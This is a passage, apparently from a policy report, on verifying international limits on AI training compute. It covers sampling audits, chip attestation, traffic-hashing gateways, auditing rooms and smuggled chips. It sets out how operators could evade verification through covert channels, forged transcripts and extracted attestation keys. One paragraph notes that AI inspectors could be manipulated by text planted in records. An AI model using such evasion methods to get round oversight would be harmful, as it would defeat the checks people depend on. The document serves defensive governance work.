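
Recomputation causes a different kind of error. During training, a chip often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later, because storing and fetching them would slow it down. The chip does the work twice, but the formula based on parameters and tokens counts it once. Suppose a developer declares 10^25 FLOP while its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. The declaration is correct if the rule counts only the operations the model needs, but a third too low if it counts everything the chips did. If a verifier always allows an extra 50% for recomputation,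 a developer that recomputes less can use the rest of the allowance to hide other work. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of operations performed to operations needed. The problem mostly doesn't arise in inference, where the two counts are normally the same.

Idle time and failed runs use up capacity without producing a model. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1, and still kept the run going more than 90% of the time. A loss of several per cent is therefore normal, but in the earlier example a remainder of that size could hide a forbidden run. Crashes leave traces, such as error logs and saved copies of the half-trained model, so a verifier should ask for evidence before accepting a crash as the explanation for lost capacity.

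A chip's speed also depends on the number format it uses. Nvidia's A100 has a peak of 19.5 trillion operations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and 624 trillion on 8-bit whole numbers. China's statistics convert capacity to 32-bit peaks. If that conversion just uses the chip's 32-bit speed, it understates what an A100 can do in 16-bit training by a factor of 16. A declaration therefore has to specify the format, and the verifier has to check that the job used it.

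Some variation in training speed is beyond anyone's control. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because temperature affects how fast chips can run.

### Padding the declared side

Because unexplained compute attracts attention, a cheater has a reason to exaggerate its legal work. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this. An operator could claim to have run the same job more times than it did, or submit code full of useless calculations that it never performed. It could also declare a large inference job whose answers it had obtained with less compute. A verifier could search for near-duplicates, inspect the code, and ask for intermediate results that only the full calculation would produce. Baker and colleagues think the useless calculations would be the hardest to catch.

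Measurements from outside the chips could help, but power use alone is only a rough check. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate that, in the worst case, power measurements cannot rule out hidden work larger than the machine's declared capacity. They also calculate that re-running declared jobs and adding other restrictions can reduce this to about 6% of that capacity.

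### Checking a sample

A verifier cannot examine every job in detail, but it doesn't need to. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of records are false, checking about 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The required sample is almost the same size for 10,000 records as for 10 million.

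| Share of records that are false | Checks for a 90% chance of finding one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 |

The formula assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If only half of such checks succeed, the verifier needs about twice as many. The operator also must not know in advance which records the verifier will check.

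A sensible cheater would hide a forbidden run in one big false record instead of hundreds of small ones. Suppose one of 10,000 records is false, but it covers 5% of all chip-hours. If the verifier picks records at random with replacement, it would need almost 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding the false one, which is more work than reading all 10,000. If it instead picks chip-hours at random and checks the job each belongs to, 59 draws are enough. Financial auditors use the same method when they sample individual dollars instead of invoices.

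### Shavit's scheme

An outsider who samples records cannot find a job that was never recorded. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, addressed this with a three-part scheme that samples the chips themselves. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

1. **On the chip.** At random moments, built-in software briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model in its memory. It then computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy, and stores it where the operator cannot change it. The timing has to be random, or the operator could swap in a different model just before each copy.
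2. **At the data centre.** The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the model along the way. For each hash, it must produce a transcript that leads to the copied weights. The verifier repeats short stretches of the training to see whether the transcript is genuine.
3. **In the supply chain.** Governments track chips from the factory and keep a directory of who owns each one, so that the verifier knows which chips to sample.

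An inspector then visits randomly chosen chips, or has the operator send them to a neutral site. The inspector checks that the serial number matches, reads the stored hashes, and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit expects that a government could defeat the chip's software protections, since it would have unlimited physical access to the chip. But most such attacks damage the hardware in ways that would be very hard to hide from an inspector.

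The sampling formula gives the number of inspections, where *f* is now the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence. This equals the share of the owner's chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip made a copy during the period. If chips make a copy every ten days on average, 95% will have made at least one in a month. Shavit calculated how many chips an inspectorate would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end.

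| Size of forbidden run (FLOP) | Inspections a year, owner of 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, owner of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.56 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they involve more chips. The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice the limit, since a copy made before a run crosses the limit can't show that the run exceeded it.

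Several companies might also pool their chips for one run, so that each contributes only a few. To address this, Shavit proposed sampling all the world's chips as if they had a single owner. For runs of about 10^25 FLOP and a world total of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimated 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million chips, which would double the number of inspections if all the chips were as fast as Shavit assumed. Raising the limit to 10^26 FLOP would cut the number by about nine-tenths.

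### What later work changed

Shavit listed the problems his scheme still had to solve, and the hardest was confirming that a training transcript is genuine. A developer might construct a false one that leads to the right weights, and no known method could provably rule this out. Baker and colleagues have since collected tests that make forgery harder. The verifier can require random starting weights and a random order of training data, which prevents a forger from choosing either to suit the result. It can also check whether the model best fits the data it was supposedly trained on last. Researchers have tried these tests only in limited experiments. A random order is also impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error.

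Shavit's method also needed chips with the right security features, and hundreds of thousands of chips without them were already in use in 2023. Scher and Thiergart begin with measures that need no new chips, such as site visits, cameras and a registry, and argue that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues add devices outside the chips, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording hashes of all traffic in and out of a data centre.

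Shavit also had no reliable way to tell other work, such as a climate simulation, from a training run. He accepted that operators would have to exempt some chips from logging, so his guarantee covered only the chips that operators let the verifier monitor. Under compute accounting, the operator has to account for a simulation's chip-hours as it would for any other job. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could repeat short sections of the simulation, or that the operator could move it to chips that are not specialised for AI.

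*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes measuring compute in the hardware itself, because declared chip numbers and job logs might not reveal deliberate misreporting. A secure device beside each chip would count operations and pass the running total along with the results, so that a model's total includes the compute used to produce its inputs. An operator could try to cheat by doing part of the training elsewhere and bringing in the result as ordinary data, which the report calls FLOP "laundering". To make this harder, the device would log the amount and a hash of all data entering the cluster from outside. A log covering a million sources would take up only about 30 megabytes. However, every operator would need devices that both it and the verifier trust.

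## Can the check work without trusting the operator's equipment or learning its secrets?

A device that counts an AI chip's operations can be trusted only as far as the people who built it. One built by Alder could report less compute than Alder used, and one built by the verifier could copy Alder's model and send it out with the count. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists this "transparency-security tradeoff" among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements.

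Nobody knows how to build a device that rival states would both trust, although that would be the obvious solution. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by altering trace impurities in its silicon, which adds no circuits and is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms controllers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both parties to a treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

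Cryptography is part of the answer. An essay in Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data, show the other only the result, and prove that the right program ran on the right data. Designs for checking compute differ mainly in whether that proof comes from the chip itself, from devices outside the chip, or from redoing some of the work.

### Chip attestation and confidential computing

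Attestation is a signed report that identifies a chip and the software running on it. A typical version has four steps:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret signing key in each chip and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signatures, but not to forge them.
2. When the machine starts, a feature called secure boot blocks basic software that the manufacturer has not approved. The chip also computes a hash of the software it loads.
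3. The verifier sends a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash. The random number stops the operator from sending an old report again.
4. The verifier checks the signature and looks for the hash on a list of approved software.

Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area where even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. Cloud companies sell it to customers who want to hide their data from the cloud company. For verification, a program the verifier had approved would run in the protected area of Alder's own chips, count the operations in each job and release only the totals. The verifier would learn which chips ran approved software and the totals both sides had agreed to share.

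Baker and colleagues think on-chip features like these could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. Some versions are already common because they protect against ordinary hackers, so the check might need little new hardware on recent chips. Operators might have to replace older or insecure chips, which would be very expensive.

The difficulty is that the operator has physical access to the chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix put a home-made device, costing less than $1,000, between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to sign attestation reports, and showed that forged reports could also undermine Nvidia's version of confidential computing. A state with its own chip laboratories should be able to mount stronger attacks.

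The manufacturer is a second weak point. China would have to trust Nvidia's signature, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Baker and colleagues propose open, heavily vetted designs for the security features, and research on scanning finished chips to see whether they match the published design. Cankaya recommends that the field "strongly de-prioritizes" this route for rival states, and the nuclear record supports his view. An American regulator checking an American company has less reason to suspect the chipmaker, so attestation could be useful at home well before it is good enough for a treaty.

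### Six layers of evidence

A verifier that can't fully trust any single device can use several that fail in different ways. Baker and colleagues used a literature review and 18 expert interviews to put together six "layers" of verification. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Logs of what each chip did | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and some chips would need replacing |
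| Network taps | Copies or hashes of data passing between machines | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Readings such as power use, to compare with declared jobs | The analysis probably needs a separate, trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of what the chips did | Depends on how well people can lie |
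| National intelligence | Information from spies and intercepted signals | Outsiders cannot easily check it |

The analogue sensors are like the current clamps and building-wide power meters that other researchers have tested. The verifier installs them, and they measure electricity instead of reading data. A compromised power meter could therefore leak much less than a compromised network tap, although Baker and colleagues still want both kinds of device vetted and constrained. The readings are only a rough check, so the verifier would also have to rerun parts of the declared jobs on other computers.

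The six layers are not fully independent. Taps and sensors both need a trusted place to analyse confidential data, so a flaw there would weaken both layers. A small, loyal team of cheaters would weaken all three layers that rely on people. But a cheater who defeats the electronics still needs technicians, and any of them might talk. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists both whistleblower protection and hardware as verification mechanisms.

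### Hashing the traffic

A verifier that cannot trust the operator's chips can instead monitor the data entering and leaving the cluster, because the results of a hidden job are of little use to the operator until they leave it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (lead author Cankaya) describes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would sit on every link between a cluster and the outside world and hash everything that passes. The verifier would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. A hash reveals almost nothing about the data, but the operator cannot later produce different data that gives the same hash.

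The device has to stop each side from cheating the other. Alder might hide messages in parts of a network packet that carry no content, such as an arbitrary connection number, or in the length of the gaps between packets. A component called an active warden overwrites the arbitrary numbers with random ones and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. If either side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so both contribute. Each locks in a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

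The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes, and Alder has to be sure that the processor sends out nothing else. The hashes leave through an optical fibre with a splitter, a piece of fused glass that sends the same light to both parties. Alder recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares the two sets. Alder also controls a final stage that re-times the signal, and a second splitter lets the verifier check that Alder has not changed anything. Both sides need to trust only the optical parts, which have no software and are fairly easy to inspect.

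Hashes do not protect data that someone can guess. Chatbots often send their answers one token at a time. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could hash all 200,000 and read every answer by matching the hashes. The paper recommends sending at least ten tokens together, or computing each hash over a longer stretch of traffic.

The results so far are calculations and a software simulation, not measurements on real hardware. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have used a reprogrammed network switch to build an active warden that works at the speed of such a link. Stock exchanges already tap and timestamp their traffic, and the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to do this in Frankfurt.

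For a cluster of 100,000 chips that serves chatbot users at full capacity all year, the operator would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of records (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The paper estimates that the hard drives would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. At the same price per drive, storing the verifier's 200 petabytes of hashes would cost about €3.6 million. The storage figures are deliberately pessimistic, since they include about 200 bytes of formatting for each token, but the costs leave out the electricity and servers that the drives need.

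The largest remaining leak is the content of the chatbot's answers. Rounding differences can change a few tokens when a verifier repeats a job, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches. An operator could choose among the tolerated answers to encode a secret message. The paper estimates that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faking hardware failures to send signals would leak only about one kilobit a day.

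Even a perfect gateway would leave two gaps. First, it cannot stop a hidden job from running inside the cluster, and some valuable results are tiny, such as a password or the answer to a yes-or-no question. Second, it cannot stop data from leaving by other routes. Alder controls the building and could try to send data by radio, through the power lines or as changes in temperature, so the scheme also needs guards and sensors.

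### A data centre that both sides trust

Hashes are useful only if someone can eventually compare them with the data. Harack and colleagues describe one workable scheme that combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified and that can run privacy-preserving computations. The operator would bring its confidential records there, and only the agreed finding would leave.

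A shared data centre raises the original problem again, because somebody has to supply its computers. In Cankaya's version, no party has to trust another's computers. The operator, the verifier and a third party each contribute a small cluster, with different hardware and software. All three clusters receive the same data and perform the same check, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. The operator sees a copy of everything that goes out. To steal the model, the verifier would have to get it out of a room whose only outside connection is a monitored fibre.

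Few organisations can build a fast AI chip from scratch, so each party would probably have to use commercial chips that it doesn't fully trust. Cankaya proposes pairing them with a very simple computer that the party does trust. The simple computer sends the AI chips a job's inputs but not the operator's declared result, then compares their result with the declared one. A sabotaged chip can't fake a match because it never receives the declared result.

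Cankaya would put this auditing room inside the operator's own data centre, so that even encrypted secrets never leave the site. The room could be as small as three server racks, but every monitored data centre would need one, and each would be another place where secrets might leak. A few shared centres would be easier to guard, although operators would have to transport their most valuable data to them. The auditing room needs stricter security than the cluster itself. At the cluster, where the concern is an operator hiding a training run, a leak of a few kilobits a day may be tolerable. In the auditing room, the verifier's own machines sit next to the operator's secrets, so even a few leaked bits could matter.

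Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the room. They let an operator prove mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it. They are still very slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters, a calculation that should take less than half a second. A verifier needs only a sample, though, and one chip could produce 300 such proofs in less than three days, which is practical for a small chatbot. Frontier models are far larger, and the proofs use whole-number arithmetic that does not reproduce the rounding on real chips.

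### Retrofitting an existing data centre

Cankaya's paper combines these parts into a system for existing data centres. He works for MIRI and presents it as a draft for other experts to criticise. Since he also led the fingerprinting work, the two papers should count as one line of research.

The draft assumes the worst case, in which two hostile governments each work closely with all their companies. Guards and sensors would continuously monitor who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, and whether the servers emit suspicious radio signals or sounds. Inspectors would take randomly chosen optical parts to a laboratory. The taps, the auditing room and its commercial AI chips could, in principle, use components already on sale.

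Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. He chose these targets because he doubts that companies or governments would accept more. He has not added up the cost of a real installation, and round-the-clock guards could be a large part of it.

He thinks perfect security is unnecessary because a party that wants to stay in the agreement must avoid detection every time it cheats. A cheater therefore loses after one mistake, as a defender usually does. The weakness, he acknowledges, is that a state could build a replica of the system, practise on it in secret, and attack the real one only with methods that had worked repeatedly. Even then, it would have to beat the taps, sensors and guards at the same time, and make the disabled devices produce plausible hashes.

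The check can also include a memory challenge, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then demands randomly chosen pieces at short notice. If the machine has kept a hidden model in memory, it won't have room for all the random data. It could fetch the missing pieces from another server, but that takes one or two microseconds, at least five times as long as reading its own memory. Filling the memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a network probe can use timing to distinguish one server's memory from another's.

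The system would capture enough to identify every calculation a model performs for a user. Cankaya believes totals such as training FLOP reveal too little about how states use AI, and wants to be able to check rules on forbidden uses. He also asks readers whether this is too ambitious. It probably is for a plain limit on training compute. To check such a limit, the verifier would need to account for large training runs but could ignore what users typed, which would leave fewer secrets to protect.

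### One training run, from commitment to verdict

Cankaya's own example follows a user's request to a chatbot. Training is harder to monitor because thousands of chips constantly exchange results over internal connections that carry far more data than the link to the outside. He suggests either sealing off the whole training cluster or tapping the internal connections too. If the cluster is sealed off, a check of Alder's declared run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP might go as follows.

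1. **Sealing.** Inspectors confirm that every cable out of Alder's 20,000-chip cluster passes through a tap. The disks that hold the training data and the saved copies of the model are outside the seal.
2. **Commitment.** Training data go in and saved copies come out for 87 days. The tap hashes all of it, and the verifier records when each hash arrives. Alder receives the same hashes and checks them.
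3. **Declaration.** Alder writes a list that matches the hashes to stretches of the run. It also records the code, the type of chip, the software versions and how the work was divided among the chips.
4. **Challenge.** The verifier picks stretches at random and sends their hashes into the auditing room over a one-way link.
5. **Matching.** Alder supplies the data for those stretches, and the three clusters in the room hash them again. If Alder cannot produce data that match, it has failed the check.
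6. **Re-execution.** Each cluster loads the saved copy from the start of a stretch, trains it on the recorded data and compares the result with the next saved copy.
7. **Counting.** The clusters count the operations in the repeated stretches and work out the total for the run.
8. **Verdict.** If all three agree, the room releases one message to both sides, saying that the sampled records are genuine and the run was below the limit.

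The verifier never sees Alder's code, data or model, but it learns roughly when traffic was heavy, which may reveal when Alder was training.

Suppose Alder had trained for twice as long and declared only the first half. The taps would hold hashes for another 87 days of traffic, which Alder would have to explain. If it claimed this was chatbot traffic, re-execution would not reproduce the hashes. If it kept the model inside the cluster until the end, the finished copy would still have to pass a tap, and no declared job would produce it. If Alder never took the model out and used it inside the seal, the taps might not record it, and the verifier would have to rely on compute accounting to notice that the chips had been in use.

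A mismatch in the sixth step does not prove that Alder lied. Chips round their results after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and those differences grow over many training steps. Cankaya argues that a verifier can reproduce the rounding exactly if the operator records a few details, such as how many requests a chip handled together. He has demonstrated this with a four-billion-parameter model answering prompts, which does not establish that it will work equally well for months of training on 20,000 chips.

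The amount of storage and computing the check needs depends heavily on how often Alder saves its model. The verifier can start repeating the run only from a saved copy, so less frequent saves mean longer stretches to repeat. The table assumes a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 5.7 terabytes per full copy, and uses the fingerprinting paper's price for hard drives. It also assumes that the verifier repeats 299 stretches on a cluster of 1,000 chips that works as efficiently as Alder's. Repeating that many gives a 95% chance of finding a false stretch if 1% are false.

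| Time between saved copies | Stretches in the run | Cost of drives for the copies | Share of the run repeated | Time needed on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,083 | €0.2 million | 14% | 249 days |
| 10 minutes | 12,500 | €1.3 million | 2.4% | 42 days |
| 1 minute | 125,000 | €12.7 million | 0.24% | 4 days |

An audit that takes 249 days would finish long after Alder had released the model. Saving a copy every minute solves that problem and costs little compared with 20,000 chips, but it sends about 760 gigabits per second through the taps, enough to fill roughly eight links of the kind the fingerprinting paper considered. If each party in the auditing room repeats every stretch itself, as Cankaya proposes, the room needs three clusters of 1,000 chips, which is much more than three racks. His estimate of the room's size may be fine for checking chatbot answers, but it looks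 too small for frontier training.

### Automated inspectors and false alarms

Re-execution shows whether a declared job is genuine. A program can then check simple facts, such as whether the job was training or whether the model is on an approved list, but rules about what people may use a model for require judgement. Cankaya expects the auditing rooms to screen millions of jobs a day, too many for human inspectors, so he would use AI programs that read the confidential records and report only a verdict.

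He also raises the most serious objection to this plan, which is that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. Even an inspector that wrongly flagged one honest job in a thousand would raise 1,000 false alarms for every million honest jobs. A real violation would be one more alarm in a long queue, and the cheater could plausibly blame it on a bug.

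A cheater could also write text into its records that manipulates the inspector, much as people trick chatbots into ignoring their instructions. Existing prototypes are modest. Cankaya describes two. One uses the chatbot Claude to judge from readings such as power and temperature whether a machine was training a model. The other reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Limiting the answers protects the operator's secrets but does not make the answers more accurate.

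The objection is much weaker for a limit on compute. The verifier checks by arithmetic whether a stretch of training reproduces the next saved copy, and it repeats hundreds of stretches instead of millions. Hardware faults would still cause some mismatches, so Cankaya wants tests to find the usual causes before anyone deploys the system, and an agreed procedure for investigating the rest. He leaves others to design that procedure.

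### What exists, and what needs years of work

Shih and colleagues, the Chinese and Western researchers who wrote about US–China verification in November 2026, divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they call complementary. Going by the labels alone, oversight means people checking people, proof means evidence that a calculation took place as declared, and infrastructure means equipment in or around the data centre.

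| Method | Approach | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Oversight | Established practice in other fields | A way to know how much they would catch |
| Power and current sensors | Infrastructure | Tests on single chips and in simulations | Purpose-built sensors and tests in real data centres |
| Traffic hashing | Infrastructure | Taps, splitters and fast hashing hardware | A complete device that has survived attempts to defeat it |
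| Chip attestation | Infrastructure | Security features in many recent chips | Features that resist the chip's owner and that rivals can trust |
| Re-execution in a guarded room | Proof | Exact repetition with small models | The room, and tests on frontier training |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proof | Slow proofs for mid-sized models | Much greater speed and exact rounding |

Cankaya's system needs all three approaches. Its taps are part of the infrastructure and its re-execution supplies the proof, but both fail if the guards let someone run an extra cable. Oversight is also not enough by itself, because inspectors without equipment can count chips and question staff but cannot see what a chip calculated last month.

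Estimates of how long the missing parts would take to build are rough. The fingerprinting paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with fairly cheap parts, and could be tested on a single server. Cankaya would prefer an active warden built into fixed circuits to a reprogrammed switch, because fixed circuits are harder to sabotage, but he says nobody has built one yet. He also lists unanswered practical questions, such as how to install the taps securely and supply them with power. A working prototype would therefore still need a long period of testing by people trying to defeat it.

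New chips take longer, and Cankaya puts their lead times at years. Cankaya also says that securing the supply chain, even for simpler processors, takes years and expensive infrastructure just to satisfy one country. Any near-term agreement would have to cover the chips that companies already own, so it would depend on devices outside those chips.

Most researchers in the field would agree that the equipment for verification is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until there is substantial progress on the open problems. But researchers have yet to build and test most of the equipment, so it is too early to call verification impossible, as David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, did in September. He told Fox News that an agreement with China would be foolish because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated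 Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

The delay is partly because nobody has decided what the equipment should prove. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a company building some of these tools, asks governments and AI companies which claims matter most. Some tools can check several rules, while others work for only one. A team that spends two years building a tool to prove which model answers the public's questions may have little to offer a government that wants to cap training runs.

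If states agreed to a pause before the verification tools were ready, they could still verify it crudely. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, suggests that they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can confirm that a building is drawing no power without using cryptography. But a shutdown would also stop the other work the chips do, such as running hospital and customer-service software. Better verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work while the pause continued.

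## What compute use would the checks miss?

Taps, sensors and re-execution work only on chips the verifier knows about. A developer could exceed a limit by using undeclared chips, or by splitting its compute use among several providers so that it stays below the limit at each one. It could also make a model much more capable without a large training run, in which case even a perfect check of training compute would find no violation.

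### Chips outside the inventory

Someone hiding a run could use fewer chips than frontier developers do by letting it run longer. At 40% utilisation, about 7,900 chips as fast as an H100 would reach 10^26 FLOP in a year. Nvidia's newer GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, has about 180 times the 16-bit peak speed of one H100, so 44 racks could do the same work in less space.

Smugglers appear to move more chips than that. The Financial Times concluded that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. At the quoted price of about $489,000 per server, each probably containing eight chips, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips, though these were spread among many buyers. Nvidia said it had no evidence of diversion. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist,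 writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A verifier that uncertain about its chip inventory cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 7,900.

Inspections do not always catch diversion. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer. The prosecutors allege that two of the men had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion worth of servers, of which at least $510 million worth went on to China. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the FBI's claim that the defendants set up bogus equipment to pass inventory audits. Such equipment could fool an inspector who only counts machines, but making a random sample of the machines run a calculation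 would expose most dummies.

A country can also make its own chips, and these never appear in export records. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. To count such chips, a verifier needs access to the factories and records of all the chips made there before inspectors arrived.

Paperwork sometimes reveals that a chip has already been diverted. In November 2026, Bloomberg found the serial number of a GB300 rack in loan filings, where a Shanghai company had offered the rack as collateral. A public warranty database showed that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese firm, had built it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Shipping such a rack to China without a US licence is illegal. Gigabyte would not say who first bought the rack, so its route remains unknown. A registry that recorded every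 resale would have identified the buyers, at least up to the first false report.

Scher and Thiergart describe another way to narrow the gap, which is to verify roughly where chips are. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's signing key, because a machine in Singapore could then answer for the chip.

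### Finding the building

The other approach is to look for the data centre. Satellites can photograph construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and thermal cameras can show whether machinery is running. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, had a thermal camera flown over xAI's data centre in Memphis. The pictures showed heat from 33 gas turbines, although the company had applied for permits for only 15. The data centre's location was already known, though, so this example doesn't show that imaging can find a hidden one.

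The table uses an H100 cluster's power draw of about 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling. Its last column is a rough judgement for a site above ground and is not based on measured detection rates.

| Chips as fast as an H100 | Power, without cooling | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | What would probably reveal the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 7.9 years | Sales records or staff |
| 5,000 | 6 MW | 19 months | Sales records or staff; from outside it resembles many other buildings |
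| 20,000 | 25 MW | 145 days | Electricity records, if someone compares them with the site's stated purpose |
| 100,000 | 125 MW | 29 days | Satellite pictures of the building and its power supply |

Researchers disagree about the risk of secret data centres, but they have different builders in mind. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, a Transformer article from around the start of 2025, that secret construction of large data centres is unlikely because of the cost, the scarcity of sites and the chip shortage. They were considering companies trying to keep up with the frontier, which need more compute every year. Scher and Thiergart, who assumed a government willing to spend heavily on concealment, think covert data centres may be hard to detect and would rather track the chips. A fixed cap helps such a government, because the site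 it needs to reach 10^26 FLOP shrinks with each generation of chips.

Secret sites are sometimes discovered, but a data centre gives less warning than an enrichment plant. Iran spent several years building a plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and Western governments exposed it in 2009, about two years before it began operating. xAI says it built its first Memphis cluster, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days inside an old factory. The best chance of discovering a small site may be a report from a technician, supplier or banker, so a verifier needs to give such people a safe way to come forward.

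Somebody can use hidden chips to break a compute cap if they collect several thousand and finish the training run before anyone notices. With fewer chips, the main effect is that the run takes longer, although several small stocks can add up to a large one.

### Many suppliers, one customer

Suppose Alder trains a model at three cloud companies in turn, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP at each and moving the saved model from one to the next. Each provider sees less than half of the 10^26 limit, but the total is 1.2 × 10^26. Only a third party that combined the providers' reports and recognised the customer as the same company would notice that Alder had exceeded the limit.

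The third party would need to know each customer's ultimate owner, the type of chip, and the dates and chip-hours used. If a customer's total is over the limit, it would also need to establish whether the jobs belonged to one run. The work is manageable because, as Transformer reports, only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to supply a frontier run. The main difficulty is intermediaries, which rent or buy chips and supply them to someone else.

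Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese games and cloud business, is the best-documented example. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carries a Reuters review of records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth US$13.3 billion in total (the headline is in Singapore dollars). Some of the largest involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At about $3.45 million each, these were probably full racks of 72 chips. If so, the order covered nearly 32,000 chips, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about five weeks.

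Reuters could not tell from the records who ultimately used the computing power or whether Chinese companies had accessed it remotely, and found no evidence in them that hardware had arrived in China. Much of this business may have been legal, because until recently US rules did not fully cover renting such chips abroad. Apex also made about $4.2 billion in advance payments to Megaspeed and other suppliers, so even Megaspeed might not have known Apex's total.

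Adding up contracts would not have produced a reliable total either. The records include about $300 million in cloud agreements between Megaspeed's subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Adding those to the sales outside the group could count the same chips twice. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* cites Bloomberg's figure of at least $4.6 billion for the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported up to November 2025, which is about a third of the contract total. A verifier should therefore add up chip-hours tied to serial numbers and require every intermediary to name its customers.

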